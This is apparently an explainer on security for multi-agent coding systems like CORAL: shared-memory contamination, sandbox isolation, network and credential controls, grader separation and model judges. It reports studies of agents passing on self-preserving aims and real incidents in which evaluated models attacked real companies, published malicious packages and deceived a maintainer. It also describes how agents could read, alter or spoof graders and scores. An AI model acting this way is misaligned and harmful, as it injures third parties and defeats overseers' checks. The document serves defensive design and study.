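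Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether an idea can spread by persuasion alone. One member of a team of six coding agents with shared files was told to spread a belief and could only send messages. An automated search had optimized the wording. Harmless beliefs, such as devotion to whales, spread with nearly every model. A belief in AI supremacy spread with three of the six models tested, while two Claude models and GPT-5.4 resisted it.

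In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and then lost their context, so only their files carried over. When the text was in a file that the software loaded into an agent's standing instructions at every start, the agent passed it on in 55% of meetings. When it was in an ordinary file, the agent passed it on in 17%, and most failures happened because the agent never brought it up. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found no sign of very successful spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and they call the risk real but currently limited. CORAL's notes are ordinary files, which should reduce spread, but its agents are instructed to read them.

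An agent can also leave an aim for a later agent to carry out. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, using 20 scenarios and 11 models. In each test, one agent's instructions gave it an unwanted aim, such as preventing its own replacement, but the agent lacked the tool or permission to act on it. A second agent then started with normal instructions, an unrelated task, the missing tool and the first agent's memory. In 58% of runs, the first agent recorded the aim and the second carried it out. When the first agent's instructions described only its values and named no aim, this happened in 18% of runs. It never happened when both agents had normal instructions.

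Das and colleagues created the unwanted aims on purpose and used an automated search to find instructions that worked, so their results don't estimate how often this happens with ordinary agents. The experiment does show that a normal agent will often act on an aim it finds in its memory. In eight tests where later agents kept adding notes, five aims were still almost fully effective after 100 unrelated sessions. The three that faded were the most harmful, and in one case a later agent had written a warning that the note was malicious.

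### What the defenses can do

In CORAL, attempts and notes both carry an agent's name, which helps to trace an error once somebody has found it. But agents write the headers of their own notes, so the name on a note is unverified. Even a reliable name would not have helped much in the experiments by Das and colleagues, because the author was a trusted member of the system.

Another option is to check a claim before it enters the store. Li and colleagues compared several rules for the check, and the table gives the range across the four model families.

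| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the cited sources | 11–100% | 10–96% |
| A language model decides | 33–100% | 32–100% |
| Two sources that are not copies of each other | 12–31% | 5–13% |
| A source labeled authoritative, with no contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% |

The rule that requires two separate sources rejects true claims more often than false ones, because a new discovery usually has only one source. It would be a poor rule for CORAL, where most useful notes begin with one agent's result. The rule based on labels does best, cutting the rate at which the reading model repeated falsehoods to between 6% and 9%. However, it depends on accurate labels, and a reworded falsehood with an authoritative label can pass. Removing duplicates, which some memory products do automatically, hardly reduced the number of false beliefs in the store.

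Das and colleagues also tested a model that read each note before storage and rejected suspicious ones. In their comparison of defenses, it cut the share of runs with a successful transfer from 71% to 34%. It caught openly harmful aims more often than those that looked like ordinary office policy. Removing the memory tool still left transfers in 11% of runs, because the first agent often saved its aim in a normal file. A team of agents can use any persistent storage as memory, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 with an internal system that nobody had intended for messages.

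Write permissions could limit the damage from a single agent. For example, each agent could have its own notes folder that the others can read but not change. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) says that developers often neglect this separation for convenience. In CORAL, every agent has full access to all notes, so one agent can correct another's mistake. With separate folders, it could only contradict the mistake in its own notes. Whatever the policy on notes, the results of Papadopoulos and colleagues are a good reason to stop agents from editing files that load into other agents' instructions.

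Skills should get a stricter check than notes, because agents reuse them without repeating the reasoning. CORAL's agents are supposed to turn only well-tested techniques into skills, but the agent that writes a skill also decides whether it has tested the technique enough. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes trying a lesson on similar tasks, on tasks at the edge of its scope, and on older tasks the agent could already do. If the lesson helps with similar tasks but fails at the edge, the system adds a condition on when to use it. Agent-1's discovery would need such a condition, because replacing vector operations with scalar ones helped at the top of the tree, where nothing else had to finish first, but raised the count to 1,183 one level down.

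People can't be expected to catch every problem in shared memory by reading it. Developers interviewed for *MemoSync* (2026), all users of coding agents, rarely read long memory files in full and typically checked them only after something had gone wrong. At the single agent's rate of 0.68 notes or skills per attempt, a CORAL team's 596 attempts on the tree-walking program would produce about 400 for people to read.

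Tying each note to a scored attempt, as CORAL's prompts encourage, is more practical. A reader can then load the code and run it again. This confirms the result but not the explanation that agents reuse, such as the GitLab lesson, which came from a correct answer.

### Working out what to recheck

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory. They found much more work on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or undoing changes to it, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

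CORAL saves a snapshot of all notes and skills at every submission, so in principle an operator could restore an earlier one, although CORAL's commands can restore only old code, not old notes. A full restore would also delete every good note written since. To remove only the damage, the operator has to know what depended on the bad note. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) represents these dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from each item to every item it contributed to. The operator has to withdraw the faulty items and everything that can be reached from them along the arrows.

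Suppose agent-1 writes at 10:00 that the tree-walking program can skip a certain safety check. This is false, but the grader's tests happen not to trigger the resulting error, so programs without the check still score well. Somebody notices the mistake at noon.

| Item | Time | Built on | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note N, agent-1 | 10:00 | – | Withdraw |
| Attempt A, agent-2 | 10:20 | N | Recheck |
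| Attempt B, agent-3 | 10:40 | A | Recheck |
| Attempt C, agent-4 | 10:50 | An attempt from 9:30 | Keep |
| Skill S, agent-3 | 11:00 | B | Withdraw and rewrite |
| Attempt D, agent-1 | 11:30 | C and S | Recheck |
| Attempt E, agent-4 | 11:40 | C | Keep |

Attempts A, B and D need rechecking with a new test that triggers the error. Attempts C and E do not, even though they came after the note. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) uses the same principle and counts an item as affected only if an explicit dependency connects it to the fault.

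CORAL's attempt files record that B came from A and that D and E came from C, but not that agent-2 had read N or that agent-1 had used S. An operator who knew that A was faulty could find B but would miss D. The snapshots show that N existed when each attempt was submitted, but not who had read it. The agents' session logs can help, because they show which files each agent opened. If the operator treats every opened note as an influence, the list will be too long, but that is acceptable when the grader runs in seconds. *MemTX* (2026), which automates this kind of repair, also can't repair what came from an unrecorded source.

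Some of the withdrawn work may be fine. If Agent-3 put the safety check back in B, for example, B will pass the new test and can return to the store. Agent-2's running session still has N in its context after the file is gone, so Agent-2 may write the claim into a new note unless the manager corrects Agent-2 or starts a fresh session.

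## How each agent's workspace is isolated

CORAL's shared folders let agents influence each other on purpose. Isolation limits what else an agent with a shell can affect. It is meant to keep agents from overwriting each other's work, protect the machine they run on, and keep them away from the outside world. A mechanism that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others. An agent with its own worktree could still delete the user's photographs or upload the code to a public website. A container would prevent the deletion, but it would not prevent the upload if its network connection were open.

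Eclipse Enclave, a tool for running coding agents, runs each session in its own container and routes the session's network traffic through a filtering gateway. A session can also have its own worktree.

### From worktree to confidential virtual machine

Git worktrees keep each agent's edits in a separate folder until someone merges them, but a program that can open one of these folders can usually open the others.

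*Operating-system permissions* can close that gap. The operating system records which user accounts may read or change each file, so if every agent has its own account, agent 1 can't open agent 2's drafts without permission. The operator has to create the accounts and give them all access to the shared folders. By default, agents started by one user all run under that user's account, so these permissions don't keep them out of each other's files.

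The host's files don't appear inside a *container* unless the operator mounts them there. But programs in the container use the host's *kernel*, the core of the operating system that handles requests for files, memory and network connections. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may therefore gain control of the host.

A *user-space kernel* reduces this risk by handling most of the requests itself. The best-known example is Google's gVisor, which runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host's kernel and passes on only a limited set of requests.

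A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices. A program that takes over this kernel still has to get past the *hypervisor*, the software that divides the physical machine among virtual ones. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* describes an experimental setup that ran agents in containers inside one virtual machine, and a plan to give them dedicated microVMs instead. Docker wanted another layer of defense and a safer way for agents to run their own containers.

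A *confidential virtual machine* also encrypts its memory so that the company operating the computer can't read it. This mainly protects the agent's data from the host, and does little more than an ordinary virtual machine to protect the host from the agent.

| Layer | What agents still share | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worktree | The repository's history, the user account, the machine and the network | Disk space for another copy of the files |
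| Separate user accounts | The kernel, installed programs and the network | Almost no running time; some setup |
| Container | The host's kernel | Usually a second or less to start; nearly full speed |
| User-space kernel | The host's kernel, through a narrower interface | Slower file and network operations; some programs don't work |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor and the hardware | Usually under a second to start; memory for another kernel |
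| Confidential virtual machine | The hardware and the machine's scheduler | About 18 seconds to start; slower storage |

The 18 seconds come from *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025), which measures the overhead of giving every agent a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine completed 380,000 small random reads from storage per second, compared with 273,000 for a confidential one and 629,000 for a storage system without virtualization. In a simulation of 10,000 agents over 12 hours, the median scheduling delay was 1.8 seconds, about twice the delay with containers, but the slowest 1% of cases took more than 38 seconds, over 22 times as long as with containers. AMD's hardware also limits each physical machine to about 500 confidential virtual machines.

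These figures hardly matter for a run like CORAL's, though they are discouraging for a cloud service that starts agents on demand. Eighteen seconds is less than 0.2% of a three-hour run, and four agents are far below the limit of 500. Slower storage could matter more if the agents compile large programs all day.

Bodea and colleagues' system, Omega, reduces overhead by running many agents in one confidential virtual machine. It uses privilege levels built into the processor. A small monitor has the highest level, the software that starts agents and enforces rules has the next, and the agents have the lowest, each in its own sandbox. Agents can then exchange data through memory instead of a network, which Bodea and colleagues say cuts the delay by more than a factor of ten. But all the agents depend on the same monitor and enforcement software, so a flaw in either could expose them all.

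### What agent 1 can reach in CORAL

At the start of a run, CORAL copies the user's repository and creates the agents' worktrees from this copy, so the user's own version stays unchanged. The worktrees are neighboring folders inside a results directory, which also holds the shared memory and the hidden grader.

The table's middle column lists what CORAL's instructions and commands provide for. The last column lists what agent 1 could do with an unrestricted shell if all agents ran under one user account, outside a container.

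| Place | Intended access for agent 1 | Possible access with an unrestricted shell |
|---|---|---|
| Its own worktree | Read and edit the files; submit them with CORAL's command | Also run Git directly and edit its own instruction file |
| Agent 2's worktree | No direct access; agent 1 can load versions that agent 2 has submitted | Read and change unfinished drafts |
| Shared attempts | Read; CORAL writes the records | Change or delete records |
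| Shared notes and skills | Read, write and reorganize, whoever wrote them | The same |
| Shared heartbeat settings | Change them with a command that protects two of the prompts | Edit the files directly |

Qu and colleagues describe no separate accounts or file permissions that would rule out the last column. Their "workspace guard" is a list of files for Git to ignore. CORAL's submission command commits everything in the worktree that Git doesn't ignore, so the list keeps the linked notes and attempts out of those commits. The guard doesn't restrict what an agent can open.

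CORAL can also run inside a Docker container, an option the paper doesn't mention. According to the instructions in a copy of Qu and colleagues' repository, a user can choose this by changing one setting. The other choices are to run CORAL directly in a terminal or in a terminal session that continues in the background. Because the setting applies to a whole run, the Docker option probably puts the manager and all the agents into one container, though the instructions aren't explicit about this.

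If the agents share one container and the same folders, the container mode adds protection for the host, because the agents can open only those of the user's other files that the container mounts. It would not separate the agents from each other. A Docker container can also normally connect to the internet unless the operator prevents it.

Some tasks can't use the container mode. A few of CORAL's built-in graders start Docker containers to test programs, and according to Qu and colleagues' project page, CORAL must then run directly on the host because it doesn't support starting containers from within a container. The programs being tested still run in containers, but the agents that wrote them, and those agents' shells, run on the host.

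According to an independent review of Qu and colleagues' code, the optional container is CORAL's strongest safety boundary. With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, CORAL turns off approval prompts and gives the agent full access to files. It seems fair to conclude, as the review does, that CORAL protects the evaluation and keeps runs apart but is not a general sandbox.

Other systems isolate smaller units. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, starts a separate container for each conversation, with its own keys and storage. OpenClaw's *Docker agent sandbox and troubleshooting* describes three options: one container per agent (the default), one per session, or one shared container. The gateway stays on the host, and only the agents' tools run in the containers.

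CORAL could do something similar by mounting only agent 1's worktree and the shared notes in agent 1's container, with the attempts as read-only files. The submission command would have to change because it writes to a Git repository that all the worktrees share. A service outside the containers could make the commits and call the grader for the agents.

### Network access

The safest network rule blocks all connections except those to destinations the task needs. For the tree-walking program, an agent needs to reach only the language model, because the code and the grader are on the same machine. A team writing a compiler may also need access to a source of software packages.

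Agents should not be able to change the rules that isolate them. herdctl, a small tool for managing groups of agents, accepts its most dangerous settings only from a central file that the agents can't change. According to herdctl's *Docker Configuration*, an agent could give itself full network access if these settings were in its working folder, because it can edit the files there.

One of CORAL's examples uses a permission file that denies the agent web search and web browsing. But CORAL copies the file into the agent's own worktree, and the file allows shell commands, which can open a connection without the web tools. Qu and colleagues don't describe what blocked internet access in their own experiments.

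A list of allowed destinations also can't control what an agent does at each one. A code-hosting site, for example, lets visitors download programs, but also open accounts and post messages. If the agents only need the programs, they can use a read-only copy on a local server instead of the site, which leaves them nowhere to post.

### A test environment with an open connection

A rule can also fail because nobody has checked that it works. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them, the earliest from April, had led to unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

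In each test, run in an environment supplied by Anthropic's partner Irregular, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines the models used were connected to the internet, so the models could leave the test environments without breaking any barrier.

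Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage. In four runs, it attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

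Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't show how often a model misuses an open connection, because Anthropic doesn't state how many of the runs took place in the faulty environments. Only Anthropic's newest model stopped, but the company warns against drawing firm conclusions from this because the three models faced different situations.

The prompt's false statement about the network probably made things worse. A model that has no reason to expect internet access can mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 first noted that its plan would be a real attack if the network was real, but then concluded again that the company was part of the exercise. An instruction about the network cannot replace a block, and it does harm if it is wrong. A simple precaution would be to try connecting to an outside address from every machine in the environment before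 the run, and to start only if every attempt fails.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its reviewers found the first suspicious records. It has promised more continuous monitoring of evaluations, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks of its partners. It also acknowledges that checking every route to the internet in advance could have prevented the incidents, and that a clear list of permitted targets might also have prevented them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same cause, but relies on Anthropic's account. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

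### A sandbox that held

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem that month, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. The agents ran in virtual machines. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do.

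In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest case it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without an instruction to deceive.

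No agent broke out of its virtual machine or attacked AISI's own systems. Both here and in Anthropic's incidents, the agents acted through a connection that the environment provided, so a stronger virtual machine would have made no difference.

The test conditions limit what these runs can show about ordinary use. Besides the missing filters, errors in some prompts made the task seem impossible to solve by the intended route. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid real targets because it thought models with safety training wouldn't need this instruction. It doesn't know when or how fully the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

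AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. It ended all the runs within an hour. AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It is now adding to these tests the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had, and it will require a reason for internet access, which it used to grant by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task has a valid solution.

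### Channels between sandboxes

One agent in AISI's tests left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created. Agents in other runs found and used this material, although each agent was in its own sandbox and nobody had set them up as a team.

Two agents can communicate whenever one can change something that the other can observe. If *n* sandboxes can all read from and write to the same service, it provides a one-way channel for each ordered pair, or *n*(*n* − 1) channels. That is 12 for four sandboxes and 9,900 for a hundred. The service doesn't have to be a messaging system, as the case of OpenAI's agents showed. Agents can also communicate through a bug tracker or a store of software packages by putting text into a description or even a file name.

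Whether agents' workspaces are isolated affects how to interpret experiments with separate agents. AISI's ten runs with unsanctioned actions were not independent, because what one agent left behind helped others. Similarly, the result of CORAL's comparison between a team and four independent agents depended on those four having no shared place to write.

An operator can look for such channels by listing every service that a sandbox can reach, along with who can write to it and who can read what is written. The operator can make many of these services read-only for the agents. In others, the operator can give each agent a separate area and clear it between runs. Where agents have to share a writable service, the operator should at least record who wrote what. In CORAL, this applies to the notes and skills, which exist for communication.

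### Credentials and identity

A network rule controls where an agent can connect, and a credential determines what it can do there. The usual advice is to keep passwords and access keys outside the sandbox. A separate program, or *proxy*, holds the real key. The agent sends it a request with a placeholder or temporary key, and the proxy adds the real one before passing the request on.

The documentation for CORAL, Qu and colleagues' system, describes a gateway for calls to the language model. The gateway holds the model provider's key and gives each agent a different proxy key. This lets the operator see which agent is making an unusual number of requests, and a proxy that supports it could cut off only that agent.

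The gateway protects the key only if the agents can't read the gateway's files. In CORAL's example, the real key is in a configuration file next to the task's other settings. An agent that runs outside a container, under the user's own account, could open that file. The gateway needs its own account, or the agents need a container that doesn't include the file.

An agent that never sees a key can still misuse it through the proxy. If the key allows deletion of a database and the proxy forwards every request, the agent can delete the database. The proxy should use a key with limited rights or check each request. In Omega, software outside the agents' sandboxes checks their communication with tools and with each other against the operator's rules, and keeps a tamper-evident log. Bodea and colleagues report that these rules prevented a range of attacks in a standard test of agent tools.

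Such rules and logs are more useful when each agent has its own identity. If four agents share one account, the operator can't withdraw one agent's access or tell which agent caused a problem. However, no internal identity system covered the accounts that AISI's agents created for themselves and passed on, and only restrictions on the outside connection could have prevented their use.

### What useful work requires

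Operators loosen a sandbox to give agents the tools they need. Software developers often use Docker, for instance, so an agent may need to build and start containers. Docker's *Advanced configurations* includes an option that gives the agent access to the Docker service. If the service is the host's own, the agent can start containers with much wider access than it has, which largely removes the sandbox's protection of the host.

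A virtual machine can avoid this conflict. Docker's *Run your coding agent in a sandbox* describes a design in which the agent has its own operating system and its own Docker service. The agent can install programs and start containers freely, and the user can delete the whole environment afterward. This stronger boundary gives the agent more freedom than a weaker one would, but it uses some extra memory.

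The agent can still change the user's project files, because Docker shares the project folder with the sandbox. Changes appear in that folder immediately, so a user who wants to review them first needs the agent to work in a separate copy, as it does in CORAL.

Adding one safeguard can weaken another. Coder, a company that sells development environments, has a firewall for agents that can run inside a Docker container. According to Coder's *nsjail on Docker*, the container then needs particular runtime settings and certain Linux capabilities, which are individual portions of an administrator's powers. The operator has to consider whether the container still isolates the agent with those powers. A filter outside the container avoids this problem because the container doesn't need the extra powers.

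Access to information is harder to replace than access to tools. An operator can install a compiler in advance or copy a package library to a local server, but can't copy the web for an agent looking for research it doesn't yet know about. Web access helped CORAL considerably on the shape-packing puzzle, where four agents working together covered 89.4% of the grid with it and 84.2% without it. Part of the gain may have come from published solutions, but using them is reasonable if the user only wants the best result.

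With CORAL's "warm start" setting, agents spend a limited session searching the literature and writing notes before they begin to code. An operator could allow web access during the first session and block it during the second. This would stop the agents from sending code out during the long coding session, but they could no longer look things up when they knew better what they needed. Any malicious instruction they had copied from a web page would also still be in their notes.

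## How the grader is kept out of the agents' reach

Every agent has to use the grader, so isolating each workspace isn't enough to protect it. Evaluator separation has to let agents submit code and receive a score without letting them influence how the grader determines it.

### One submission, step by step

Suppose agent-3 has finished a new version of the tree-walking program and runs CORAL's submission command with a one-line description. Qu and colleagues list seven steps that follow the submission.

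| Step | What CORAL does | Under agent-3's control | Outside its control, by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit | Saves every file in the worktree that Git doesn't ignore | The files and the description | The commit's identifier |
| 2. Load | Imports the grader from the run's private folder | Nothing | The choice of grader |
| 3. Grade | Runs the grader in a child process (a program started by another program), for at most 300 seconds unless the task sets another limit | The code that the grader executes | The tests, the scoring rule and the time limit |
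| 4. Compare | Compares the score with agent-3's previous best | Nothing | The resulting status |
| 5. Record | Writes a file to the shared attempts folder | The description | The score, status and feedback |
| 6. Snapshot | Saves a copy of the shared notes and skills | Whatever agent-3 wrote in them | The time of the snapshot |
| 7. Count | Adds one to the team's number of submissions | When to submit | The count |

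A score better than agent-3's own best gets the status "improved", an equal one "baseline" and a worse one "regressed". A version that needs 1,150 cycles can therefore count as improved even if agent-1 has already reached 1,120. If the grader returns no score, the status is "crashed", and if it runs out of time, "timeout".

The last column describes what happens if agent-3 runs only this command. Because agent-3 has a shell and can run others, the column is accurate only if something also blocks agent-3's access to the grader's files, the grader's process and the record of scores.

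### Four separations

An agent could raise its score illegitimately by reading the grader, changing it, interfering with the process that runs it, or altering the recorded score. Preventing one of these doesn't prevent the others.

The harm from letting agents read the grader depends on the task. For the tree-walking program, there is little to hide because the task description already says that the program must be correct and use few cycles. For placing models on graphics processors, the grader generates random tests, and an agent that could predict them could tune its program to those cases alone. Secrecy may also lead agents to test less. They tested none of their submissions on the placement task before sending them in, but tested most of them on transaction scheduling.

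Changing the grader is worse than reading it, because the agent could then give itself any score. A read-only copy prevents this while still letting agents see how the grader works. An agent can also interfere with the grader's process without changing its files, for example by stopping it or replacing a library it loads. If the score depends on running time, other agents can distort it, even by accident, by using the processor heavily. An agent that can edit the record of scores can change its score without touching the grader.

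The table compares three common arrangements.

| Protection | Hidden folder, same user account | Separate account on the same machine | Remote scoring server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can't read the grader | Only if they don't look for it | Yes, through file permissions | Yes, the files are elsewhere |
| Agents can't change the grader | Only if they don't try | Yes, through file permissions | Yes |
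| Agents can't interfere with its process | No, programs under one account can stop each other | Mostly, but they share the processor, memory and disk | Mostly, but they can flood it with requests |
| Agents can't alter the recorded score | No, if they can write to the folder | Yes, if only the grader's account can write records | Yes, the server keeps the log |

*reef-eval*, an open-source tool for testing agents that learn during a run, follows the server model. The scoring program, called the judge, runs in its own container with all the scoring code and data. An agent sends a candidate to a web address and gets back the score, the best score so far and the number of submissions it has left. The judge records and timestamps every submission in its own log. A task can also include a final judge, which runs hidden tests once on the best submission and then closes the session. For development,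 users can run the same judge without containers, but the tool never treats those scores as trusted.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a compromise between these arrangements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on real software issues, and METR then ran tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions. The agent never saw these tests, which METR thought made reward hacking much less likely. But METR ran them in the agent's environment, because missing software in another environment could have caused false failures. Any changes the agent had made to its environment would still have been in place during the tests. The method is also better suited to a single evaluation at the end of a task than to CORAL, where agents keep working after every score.

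### What keeps agents away from CORAL's grader

Qu and colleagues write that the grader's code is "inaccessible to agents". At the start of a run, CORAL copies the code into a private folder and links only public folders into the agents' worktrees. An agent that stays in its worktree and uses CORAL's commands will not see the grader. On their project page, they go further and list preventing agents from accessing or modifying the evaluation as one of the manager's tasks.

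Neither description includes a mechanism that would stop a shell command from opening the private folder. The paper's design makes file permissions hard to use, because agent-3 starts the submission command from its own shell and the command then loads the grader. If the command runs under agent-3's account, that account needs permission to read the grader for submissions to work. CORAL's optional container probably doesn't help, since it seems to hold the grader along with the agents.

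Qu and colleagues write on the project page that agents can "stalk other agents' workspaces" to learn from their progress. This may refer only to submitted attempts. But if an agent can open another agent's worktree, it can probably open the private folder too, because both are inside the same results directory.

The paper's version hides the grader from the agents but does not block access to it. Hiding it is a sensible precaution against accidental edits and keeps answers out of an agent's context during normal work, but it is much weaker against an agent that searches for a way to raise its score.

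The recorded scores have even less protection, because they are in a public folder that CORAL links into every worktree. A false record would mislead the other agents, which use the leaderboard to choose what to build on. It would also mislead the manager, which checks this folder every five seconds and uses the scores to decide whether an agent has stopped improving. According to an independent review of Qu and colleagues' code, CORAL also keeps a version history of the public folder, which could help an operator spot an altered score. However, the history is on the same machine, so an agent with enough access could alter it too.

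*Creating a new CORAL task*, a guide from Human-Agent-Society, which publishes the code, describes a later version that grades with a *daemon*, a program that runs continuously in the background. The daemon puts the submitted commit in a temporary worktree, grades it there and then deletes the worktree. In the paper's version, the grader works in the agent's own worktree, where files could change during grading and a file that Git ignores could affect the score without being part of the saved attempt. The temporary worktree removes both problems. The grader also has its own Python libraries, so an agent that alters a library in its worktree doesn't alter the grader's copy.

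The daemon should also make it easier to run the grader under a separate account, because agents no longer need to load the grader. But the guide includes no step for setting up such an account, and the answer keys can still be in the private folder. The standard setup also installs the grader in "editable" mode, so Python normally loads the code from its original source folder. An operator would have to protect that folder too.

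Files outside the private folder can also leak answers or let agents tamper with the test data. The guide warns task authors not to leave an answer key among the starter files, because every agent receives a copy of them. If the grader reads its test data from the submitted files, an agent can edit the data instead of improving its program. The grader can save a log for each attempt, and CORAL links these logs into all the worktrees, so the author has to keep hidden test cases out of them.

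An operator who wants stronger separation can still use CORAL. *reef-eval* includes an adapter that runs CORAL against *reef-eval*'s own judge, so the authoritative scores stay outside the agents' container.

### Running code that an agent wrote

Even a well-protected grader has to run the code that agents submit. When the grader starts agent-3's program, the program normally gets the grader's permissions, so it could read the answers even though agent-3 can't. Moving the grader to a remote server doesn't solve this, because the server would then be running the agent's code.

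How the grader runs an agent's program affects whether that program can interfere with scoring. Human-Agent-Society describes CORAL's convention as having the grader import a function from the agent's file and call it. If the grader does this in its own process, the agent's code shares the scoring code's memory and can read or change it. CORAL also provides a helper that runs the agent's program in a separate process, which protects the grader's memory but not files that both processes have permission to open.

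A safer design runs the submission in a sandbox that contains only the program and its inputs. The answers and scoring code stay outside, and the grader treats the sandbox's output as data to check.

The Erdős task suits this design well. An agent's program has to produce a function *h* on the interval from 0 to 2, with values between 0 and 1 and a total area of 1. The quantity to minimize is the largest value, over all shifts *k*, of

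∫ h(x)(1 − h(x + k)) dx,

where the integral covers only the part in which both functions are defined. The grader checks the two conditions on *h* and calculates the integral itself. Suppose a program returns *h* = 1/2 everywhere and claims to have beaten the record of about 0.381. The grader will find the largest overlap at *k* = 0, where it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 2 = 0.5, and it can ignore the claim.

By contrast, the minimal grader that Qu and colleagues provide as a template for task authors uses the number printed by the agent's program as the score. An author who copied it without adding a check would let every program set its own score. The template also returns a crashed program's error output as feedback. This helps with debugging, but if the program can read the answers, an error message can reveal them to the agent and bring them into the shared attempts.

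Performance tasks are harder because the score depends on how a program runs as well as on what it produces. On the tree-walking task, the agents edit code that builds instructions for the simulated processor. A sandbox could run this code and pass the finished instructions to the grader, which could then run them on its own copy of the simulator and count the cycles. If a program runs on real hardware, the grader should time it from outside the sandbox, because the program may be able to tamper with a clock inside.

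Programming contests have long had to run code from strangers. *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* describes software that runs each contestant's program under an unprivileged account in its own container, with no access to the Docker service. Before the software unpacks, builds or runs any entry, it checks that the host's protections are active, including filters on the requests a program can make to the kernel. Checking before the build matters because build scripts can run code too. The software makes some of these checks on a real test container, since a configuration file shows only the intended protections.

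CORAL leaves most of this to the author of each task, and its basic template only starts another process.

### Agents as judges

A program can count cycles, but it can't measure how good a web page looks or how convincing a legal memo is. For those kinds of work, the grader is often a language model with a *rubric*, a list of criteria to score.

An agent is a poor grader of its own work. OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications* reports that, in Anthropic's experience, agents consistently overrate their own mediocre work. One likely reason is that an agent's context already contains its arguments for every choice it made. If a wrong assumption led it to write a faulty function, the same assumption can make the function look correct on review. A separate grader can review the work without those arguments in its context.

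Anthropic's design for building complete web applications uses three agents. A planner turns a short request into a detailed specification, and a generator builds the application in stages. An evaluator operates the running application through Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, and sends the generator feedback based on set criteria. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026), this division of labor is meant to keep the work coherent and improve its quality over sessions of several hours.

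Anthropic took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces, say, images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The analogy is loose because those networks are trained against each other, while Anthropic's agents only exchange feedback. Anthropic also had to break questions such as "Is this design good?" into criteria that a model could grade.

*Judge criteria*, from the agent-testing framework Harbor, gives an example of such a rubric. Harbor's rubrics can combine yes-or-no questions, ratings on a short scale and scores from 0 to 100, each with its own weight. Suppose a program gets 1 for correctness, 0.75 for readability and 0.6 for test coverage, and readability counts double. The weighted average, which CORAL also uses to combine scores, is (1 + 2 × 0.75 + 0.6)/4 = 0.775. If the judge rates readability slightly too high, at 1, the total rises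 to 0.9. CORAL would record this error as progress because it marks any strictly higher score as "improved".

A judge also can't find a fault it has no way to see. Claude Code has a command that keeps an agent working until a second model confirms that the agent has reached its goal. According to FlowMCP's *Harness and /goal*, the second model reads only the session transcript and can't open files or run tests. If the agent writes that all tests pass without showing the results, the second model can't check the claim. Harbor can instead give a judge selected files, or use a judging agent that explores the files and runs commands. An evaluator that operates the finished application can notice a button that does nothing, even though the button's code might look fine.

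A judge that can use tools also needs limits. In agent-exam's *Writing judges*, the judging agent works on a copy of the submitted files. With most of the supported coding tools, it can read and search the copy but not change it, which keeps it from repairing the work it is supposed to grade. The judge still reads text that another agent wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection.

CORAL gained judges of this kind three weeks after its paper came out. Human-Agent-Society (2026) announced two packages that start Claude Code as the judge for open-ended tasks such as reports, memos and legal analysis. One uses a fixed rubric, and the other uses a rubric that changes automatically during the run. A changing rubric can add a criterion that nobody thought of at the start, but it makes scores from different times hard to compare. If the rubric becomes stricter, a better memo may score lower than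 an earlier one, and CORAL would mark it as "regressed". Rescoring the best earlier attempts after each change would avoid this but would require more calls to the judge.

### Errors that judges share with agents

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared how models and people judged chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own answers a 25% higher win rate. But GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, and Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish that models generally favor their own answers.

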